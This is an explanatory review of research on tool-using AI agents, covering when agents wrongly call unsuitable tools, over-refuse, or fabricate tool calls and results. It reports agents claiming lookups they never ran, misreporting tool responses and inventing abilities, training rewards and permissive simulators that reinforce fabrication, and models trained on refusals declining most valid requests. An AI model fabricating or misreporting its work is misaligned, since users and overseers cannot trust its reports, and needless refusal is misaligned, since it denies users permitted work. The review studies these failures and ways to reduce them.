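| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
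| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.4 has the best decision score and the second-worst official score, though the top five are too close for their order to mean much. Most of the models change data in around 40% of the cases where they should wait. The figures combine 116 cases with a missing function and 107 with a missing value, so they don't measure irrelevance detection alone.

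Changes to the prompt show that the official score rewards acting without asking. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 not to ask questions and to act directly, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its decision score hardly changed. Telling Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing improved its decision score by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

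### An agent that never calls a tool

An agent can get a perfect score on BFCL's separate irrelevance items by answering every request with "I can't help with that". It would pass all 1,124 of them but none of the 16 relevance items, and would score 98.6% if the two groups were pooled.

A confusion matrix, which counts each combination of what the request needed and what the agent did, exposes the problem. Suppose that 1,000 users write to the shop, and a tool fits 900 of their requests:

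| Agent | Tool fits, calls it | Tool fits, declines | No tool fits, makes a call | No tool fits, declines | Irrelevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Always calls | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Willing | 855 | 45 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Cautious | 720 | 180 | 5 | 95 | 95% |

The agent that never calls a tool and the agent that always calls one both average 50% across solvable and unsolvable requests, as they would in Liu and Han's test. The willing agent gets 95% of solvable requests and 80% of unsolvable ones right, while the cautious agent gets 80% and 95% right, so both average 87.5%.

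In the shop, though, the willing agent makes 65 mistakes and the cautious one makes 185, because most requests are solvable. The cautious agent makes 15 fewer wrong calls but 135 more needless refusals, so it is the better choice only if a wrong call does more than nine times as much harm as a needless refusal. That could be true if the tools move money, but probably not if they look up opening hours. An irrelevance score is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of valid calls and some idea of how often users make requests that no available tool can meet.

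### A Nintendo tool for a PlayStation game

An irrelevance test also gets harder the more closely the wrong tool resembles the right one. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool is `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, which takes a game title and a region. The tool can't answer the question, but "Spider-Man" fits the title parameter and "Canadian" fits the region, and models often call the tool anyway.

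Liu and colleagues call this tendency structural alignment bias. In their notation, a tool *t* has a function *f*ₜ and a set of parameters *P*ₜ, and a request *q* has a goal *g*_q and a set of details *A*_q. The bias concerns cases that meet two conditions:

- *f*ₜ ≢ *g*_q, meaning that the tool's function doesn't serve the user's goal.
- *A*_q ≅ *P*ₜ, meaning that the details and the parameters match one to one, with each detail a valid value for its parameter and none left over on either side.

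The SABEval test set is built from tools in BFCL and another benchmark, ACEBench. The subject of each tool is replaced with a blank, so a tool that recommends sandals for a foot condition becomes a template that can also produce a tool for hiking shoes. Each test case pairs a request written for one version with the tool from another, so the right response is always to make no call. The 101 templates gave 5,050 cases.

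For comparison, they also paired requests with randomly chosen tools, which they say is how earlier tests typically worked. These are the percentages of cases in which each model started a tool call:

| Model | Random tool | Tool with matching parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.86 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.67 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.51 |

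All five models are nearly perfect on the random test, but it overstates their ability to detect irrelevance. A random tool usually serves another purpose and has parameters that don't fit the request, so a model can pass by noticing only that it has nothing to put in the parameters. Real candidate sets are harder, since a company's tools for orders, invoices and returns may all take the same kind of identifier. BFCL's irrelevance items must also be harder than random pairs, because models score between 60% and 80% on them.

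The errors became more frequent as more details in the request matched the tool's parameters. When Liu and colleagues added four parameters to each tool and the corresponding details to the requests, Qwen3-14B made a wrong call in 90.44% of cases.

They then removed the match without changing the request. With one extra parameter per tool, Qwen3-8B made wrong calls in 53.4% of cases. Replacing a parameter with one not mentioned in the request reduced this to 23.2%, although the tool was just as useless as before. Word overlap doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers moved details from the parameters into the tool's description, the tool's text became more similar to the request, but wrong calls became less common.

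All these models are small, and each case offers a single tool in a single turn, so the rates don't carry over to leading models in long tasks. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Qwen3-32B made more wrong calls than the smaller Qwen3 models. Reasoning before answering helped but left many errors, lowering Qwen3-14B's error rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a subset of the cases.

### Adjusting the model's attention

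Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models use components called attention heads to pass information between parts of the text, such as the tool definition and the request. The researchers estimated how much each of these connections affects the choice between calling and declining, both in the original cases and in altered ones where either the tool was right or the parameters no longer matched. By comparing the results, they found one group of connections that checks whether the tool serves the goal and another that matches details to parameters. When the matching group was stronger, the model tended to call a tool that didn't fit.

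Their remedy strengthens the connections that check the goal and weakens those that match parameters, with no further training. They compared it with other remedies on Qwen3-8B, using templates that they hadn't used to find the connections. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary single calls in ACEBench, where they reported it:

| Remedy | Wrong calls, original tools | Wrong calls, four more parameters | Valid single calls |
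|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 82.4% | 71% |
| An instruction to point out when no tool fits | 19.9% | 66.2% | 72% |
| A full example of a refusal in the prompt | 63.7% | 97.0% | – |
| Adjusted attention | 4.3% | 11.1% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on SABEval | 1.4% | 4.4% | – |

Adjusting the attention lowered Qwen3-8B's score by four points on single calls but raised it by four on requests that need several calls at once. The other models' scores mostly changed by a point or two in either direction. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a commercial model through an API can't apply it.

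Adding an example to the prompt made performance much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that another complete tool definition draws the model's attention to structure, even when the example ends in a refusal. Fine-tuning worked best, but the test cases came from the same generator as the training cases. Without the fine-tuned model's score on valid calls, we also can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a general tendency to call tools less often.

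### Training a model to decline

Training on refusals can make a model too reluctant to call tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on their own simulated office tasks together with public tool-use data that included stock refusals. The model learned to refuse far too often, and its accuracy on BFCL's original single-turn tasks fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results on the office tasks still looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals brought BFCL accuracy back to 84.8%, but the model then became worse at declining.

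Training on near misses, in which a tool looks suitable but can't do what the user asked, worked better. A model trained with these refusals matched the original model's irrelevance detection and had a slightly higher BFCL average (70.0% compared with 68.7%), but it became less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that learning to decline when a tool was absent didn't teach the model to decline off-topic requests. Refusal seems to depend on the cues in the training examples, so a developer would need examples of each kind of situation in which the model should refuse.

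Training can also make a model worse at recognising that no tool fits. *TOUMAII* (2026), which presents a large collection of preferred and rejected tool calls, reports eight training runs of Granite-4.1-3B on 50,000 examples each. In four of them, accuracy on BFCL's live calls rose from 76.5% to between 77.4% and 77.8%, but irrelevance detection fell from 76.0% to between 65.8% and 69.2%. The relevance score rose from 81.25% to 87.5%, a difference of one test item. In the other four runs, irrelevance detection stayed within about two points of the original and live accuracy fell slightly.

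Hammer, a family of models from 2025, was trained using both irrelevant-tool examples and function masking. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, Hammer's developers found that models relied too much on the naming habits of their training data, so they hid the function names during training. If `get_order` appears under a meaningless name, the model has to read the description to learn what the tool does. Masking should help with tools that have misleading names. It may help less with the PlayStation request, because the title and region still fit their parameters when the function's name is hidden. It could also hurt valid calls to poorly documented tools, whose names are sometimes the best clue to their purpose.

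When2Call, a benchmark by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), tests whether a model can choose correctly between making a call, asking a follow-up question and declining. An agent that always declines scores badly because some cases require a call or a question. Training on the same three-way choice would penalise needless refusals as well as wrong calls. It would also distinguish requests that lack a needed value from requests that no available tool fits, which a plain irrelevance score can't do.

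Changing the reward can be enough to reduce tool calls on requests that need no tool. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer led models to call tools increasingly often during training. When they also rewarded efficiency, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer tool calls and a 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, with no loss of accuracy on maths problems.

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and have a second model review each call before it runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a GPT-4o reviewer raised irrelevance detection on BFCL from 84.9% to 89.6%. At first, it also rejected valid calls as "incomplete" because they had no results, even though they had not run yet. The researchers had to rewrite its instructions to reduce these errors.

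### Making unsolvable tasks on purpose

Generated environments are well suited to producing the missing examples. A developer can make two copies of a solvable task. One copy lacks a tool that the solution needs, as in BFCL's missing-function items, and the other replaces that tool with a similar one that takes the same parameters but can't do the job, as in SABEval. The agent earns reward for completing the original task and for honestly refusing in the copies. Since the user's request is worded the same way in all three, the agent can do well only by checking what the tools do.

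Removing a tool doesn't always make the task impossible. In some of Liu and Han's pairs, a model reached the correct result another way after a function was removed. If the shop loses its `change_address` tool, an agent might still be able to cancel the order and place it again with the new address. A strong model can search for these workarounds and find some of them, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The developer also has to decide whether the customer would accept the workaround, for example if the bottle now costs more.

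## Invented tools, arguments and results

An agent that should decline a request or ask a question may instead invent what it lacks. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where a water bottle is but gives no order number. The agent has `get_order`, which requires one, and no tool for tracking parcels. It could go wrong in four ways:

| Failure | Example | Can a schema validator catch it? | What else would catch it |
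|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | The agent calls `track_parcel`, which isn't in the candidate set | Yes, if it also checks names | – |
| Invented argument | It calls `get_order` with a made-up order number | Only if the value has the wrong type or format | Looking for the value in the conversation and earlier responses |
| Claimed call | It calls nothing but tells the customer that it has looked up the order | No, because there is no call | The log of executed calls |
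| Misreported response | Once it has the number, it finds that the order is "delivered" and tells the customer that the bottle is on its way | No, because the call was valid | Comparing the answer with the response |

A call is fabricated if the tool or an argument is invented. A result is fabricated if the agent claims to have made a call and presents as tool output an answer that no tool returned.

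### What a validator catches

A validator that checks only arguments can miss an invented tool, because a tool that doesn't exist has no schema to compare the call with. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tested ten models through two interfaces, using prompts designed to provoke mistakes. One interface was the provider's API, which restricted calls to the supplied schemas, and the other had the model write its call as plain JSON for a separate program to parse. The models called nonexistent tools 34 times in plain JSON and three times through the restricted interface, and all three came from two small open models.

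When Iyer filled in 400 calls with arguments meant for other tools, 61 passed a full schema check because the tools shared field names and types.

One such value can make the final answer wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted each agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agents hadn't invented these values, but they often failed to notice that the response was about the wrong thing.

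Gurram also found that agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The 13 models were mostly old or small, and the problem arose largely because the harness let a model write a call and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer without running the call. Stopping the model after each call would prevent this.

People don't reliably notice when an agent claims a tool call it never made, either. Three annotators reviewed 100 runs, and the majority accepted eight answers from agents that had described a plausible result without running a tool. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes storing the supporting passage and the preceding calls for each claim in an answer, so that a program could check the claim against the log.

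### The Reasoning Trap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes it invent more. They took 296 tools from a safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. In the no-tool test, the user names a tool but the model has none. In the distractor test, the user describes a need, such as a weather report, and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator. The model can't answer either request from general knowledge, so it should say that it lacks the tool.

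Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a hallucination if the tested model called the missing tool, claimed to have used it, used the distractor or answered the question anyway. The rates therefore include calls to real but unsuitable tools as well as invented tools and false claims of tool use.

Some models did badly even before reasoning training. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

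Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tool-use tasks. One version had to reason before each call and another called tools directly. They also tried two remedies on the reasoning version:

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
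| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, with an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning doubled the reward but made the model hallucinate in nearly every test. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks still rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so the training didn't make it worse at tool use in general. Its instruction-following scores fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 on one benchmark and from 60.8 to 59.4 on another.

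The instruction barely helped. The preference training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In the better response, the model said that a tool was missing, or used the tool if it was available. DPO undid about 60% of the increase in hallucination, but also about half of the gain in reward.

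Yin and colleagues also trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that don't involve tools. As the model got better at maths, it hallucinated more on both tests.

They also compared existing models with and without reasoning. In some pairs the developers had trained a separate reasoning model, and in others the same model could switch its reasoning on or off:

| Model | Type of comparison | No tool | Distractor |
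|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct model and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct model and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Separate versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
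| Qwen3-235B | Separate versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Separate versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All 16 rates rose, but some changes were tiny. Qwen3-8B's increase on the no-tool test was four responses out of 296. Even with reasoning, the larger models also hallucinated far less than the trained 7B model.

### Inside the trained models

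Yin and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each layer's activity before and after the maths training. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activity have the same structure and 0 when they have nothing in common. It stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. They interpret the drop as damage to how the model represents tools.

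The paper's appendix weakens this explanation. After the SynTool training, which produced the 90.2% and 100% rates, similarity fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers for both tool requests and maths problems. So hallucination can increase greatly even when the disturbance isn't specific to tool requests.

They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct from hallucinated responses using the maths-trained model's internal activity. Classifiers using the late layers did best, with over 64% accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance. This shows where in the model the two kinds of response differ, but doesn't explain why.

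### Whether reasoning is the cause

The comparison between the two SynTool versions is the strongest evidence that reasoning matters, because they had the same data, reward and training settings. But the reasoning version's reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct version, so its extra hallucination could come from learning the task more thoroughly. Comparing the two at the same reward would help. Yin and colleagues saved the model every 100 training steps, so they could test the reasoning version from when its reward was about 0.28.

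The comparisons of existing models are weaker evidence. Separate versions of a model can differ in their data and rewards as well as in how much they reason. Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem, but the distractor test's prompt told reasoning models to think before calling functions, so the instructions differed too.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set a strict standard for claims of this kind. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, both relative to a matched control. A trade-off requires

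Δ*R* > δ_R and Δ*F* < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, chosen before the test. Both results must also be statistically reliable. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on reasoning and factual reliability and found no comparison that met the standard. They point out that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

There seems to be no direct replication of the two tests on newer models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) interprets the result as a failure to abstain when uncertain, but doesn't repeat the experiment. Related tests give mixed results:

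- In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on questions about controlled worlds, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it had been shown from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the same pattern.
- In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at abstaining by 4 to 13 points, but made another model worse.
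- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models pairs of tasks in which the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Across the models, the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks.

Reasoning training of the kind Yin and colleagues used can greatly increase fabrication in a small model, and the increase also appears in larger models from several developers. The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, because it isn't clear that reasoning itself is responsible or that more capable models must fabricate more.

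### Letting the agent change tools or ask

An earlier remedy, first released in December 2024, gave the agent an alternative when it couldn't make a valid call. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides tool hallucinations into selection errors and usage errors. Selection errors include calling an unrelated or nonexistent tool and repeating a call that has already returned the same result. Usage errors include malformed calls and made-up argument values. The categories don't include claimed calls or misreported responses.

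Xu and colleagues' method, Relign, gives the agent two new actions. It can use `ChangeTools` to request different tools and `TalkToUser` to ask the user for missing information. To teach these actions, they took 10,000 ToolBench examples, replaced the tools in 3,000 and removed necessary details from another 3,000. After supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO to train the model to rank correct tool calls above the new actions, and the new actions above hallucinated calls.

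They tested the models on 348 ordinary tasks, 262 with missing details and 348 with the wrong tools. In this table, "reliable success" excludes successes that depended on a hallucinated call:

| Model | Reliable success | Hallucinated calls | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 62.5% → 69.1% | 56.5% → 18.3% | 3.7 → 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% → 77.2% | 50.8% → 14.6% | 2.2 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1% → 73.0% | 49.2% → 17.6% | 2.4 → 1.7 |
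| GPT-4o, without Relign | 74.8% | 8.3% | 1.4 |

The usual pass rate obscures much of the problem because it includes successes that depend on hallucinated calls. Before Relign, Llama 3.1 passed 82.6% of tasks, but such successes made up 17.3% of all tasks.

Relign reduced hallucination and improved success, including on the ordinary tasks. This is evidence against the conclusion in *The Reasoning Trap* that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes an agent less useful. But Xu and colleagues didn't start with a model trained to reason, and such a model may be harder to correct.

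The tests also favour Relign somewhat, because the altered test tasks resemble the altered training tasks, and GPT-4o judged hallucinations in both training and testing. The gains were smaller on APIBench, which wasn't in the training data. When the correct documentation was provided, Relign reduced Llama 3.1's hallucination rates from 7.8–10.4% to 3.2–7.7%, depending on the library.

### Errors after a real response

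Relign can't prevent an agent from misreporting a tool's response. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a data set of 48,741 examples to help detect such errors. They started with ToolACE's dialogues and used language models and programs to introduce errors. For example, they changed a number in a tool's response so that a previously correct answer contradicted it.

They also collected 9,163 natural answers from four open models, where judge models looked for errors. The study reports 2,155 hallucinated natural answers, which would be about 24% of the collection:

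| Error | Example in the shop | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something the user needs | Mentioning only one of two orders | 32.7% |
| Adding something unsupported | Giving a delivery date that isn't in the response | 29.8% |
| Inventing an ability | Offering to phone the courier when no tool can do so | 23.3% |
| Contradicting the response | Describing a delivered order as on its way | 14.2% |

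Outright contradictions were the least common. An agent that reads the status and price correctly can still mislead a customer by offering a service that doesn't exist.

A small model trained on *ToolHACE* was the best at locating the faulty text. It scored about 79 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and reaches 100 for perfect detection. Kimi 2.6 scored 68 without special training, and the best detector trained on other data scored 47. But most of the test errors came from the same procedures as the training errors, and those procedures can leave clues. For example, 99% of the examples with an invented ability originally ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", and Ivanov and colleagues had to rewrite them.

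### Three proposed causes

One possible cause of fabricated calls is that models remember tool names from training and use them when they don't apply. The household game described earlier gives this some support, because a model trained on one set of tools made mostly invalid calls when the tools were regrouped. But that experiment didn't vary how familiar the names were. Remembered names also don't easily explain why maths training increased hallucination.

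Another possible explanation is that training rewards completing tasks and never rewards declining them. The evidence for this is stronger but still indirect. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, increasing the ToolBench training data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples improved success but didn't reduce hallucination. Supervised training that included the altered examples cut Llama 3.1's hallucination rate from 50.8% to 23.4%, even before DPO. Rewarding completion could also explain the effect of maths training, because every maths problem has an answer and admitting ignorance gets no reward. However, the version of Qwen2.5 trained to call tools directly hallucinated much less than the reasoning version, even though both had the same reward, so the reward probably isn't the full explanation.

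The pass rate also depends heavily on the checker. When Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash with two checkers, a crude comparison with reference texts passed 63.4% of them, while a program that checked the calls and the values in the answer passed 5.6%. Using the crude comparison as a training reward would reinforce many fabricated results.

The third proposed cause is a permissive simulator, which accepts malformed or invented calls and returns plausible data. Suppose a customer wants to return a bottle but gives no order number, and the agent makes one up. A simulated shop with a database returns an error. If a language model simulates the shop and is prompted to be helpful, it may instead generate a delivered order that includes a bottle, and the agent can then complete the return and receive the reward. If the attempts that ask the customer for the number receive no reward,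 GRPO makes the agent more likely to invent one.

Some simulators are more likely than others to accept invented arguments. StableToolBench's GPT-4 simulator always tries to provide useful content, while SynthTools first checks parameter names and types. To reject an invented order number, a simulator also needs a record of which orders exist.

The argument is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it directly. Agent World Model's comparison of generated code with GPT-5's simulation came closest, but it measured task success rather than fabricated calls. In *ToolRLA* (2026), hallucinated tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1% after GRPO, in a system that answered unknown tool names with an error and a list of valid names. The system also listed all the tools in the prompt and trained on examples of recovery, so the effect of the errors alone is unknown. Permissive simulators can't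 be the only cause, because the maths training that increased hallucination used no simulator.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a strict simulator and one with a permissive one, and then count fabricated calls on unseen tools. But a strict simulator would do little to prevent misreported responses or calls the agent claims but never made. To discourage those, the reward would have to compare the agent's answer with the call log and with what the tools returned.
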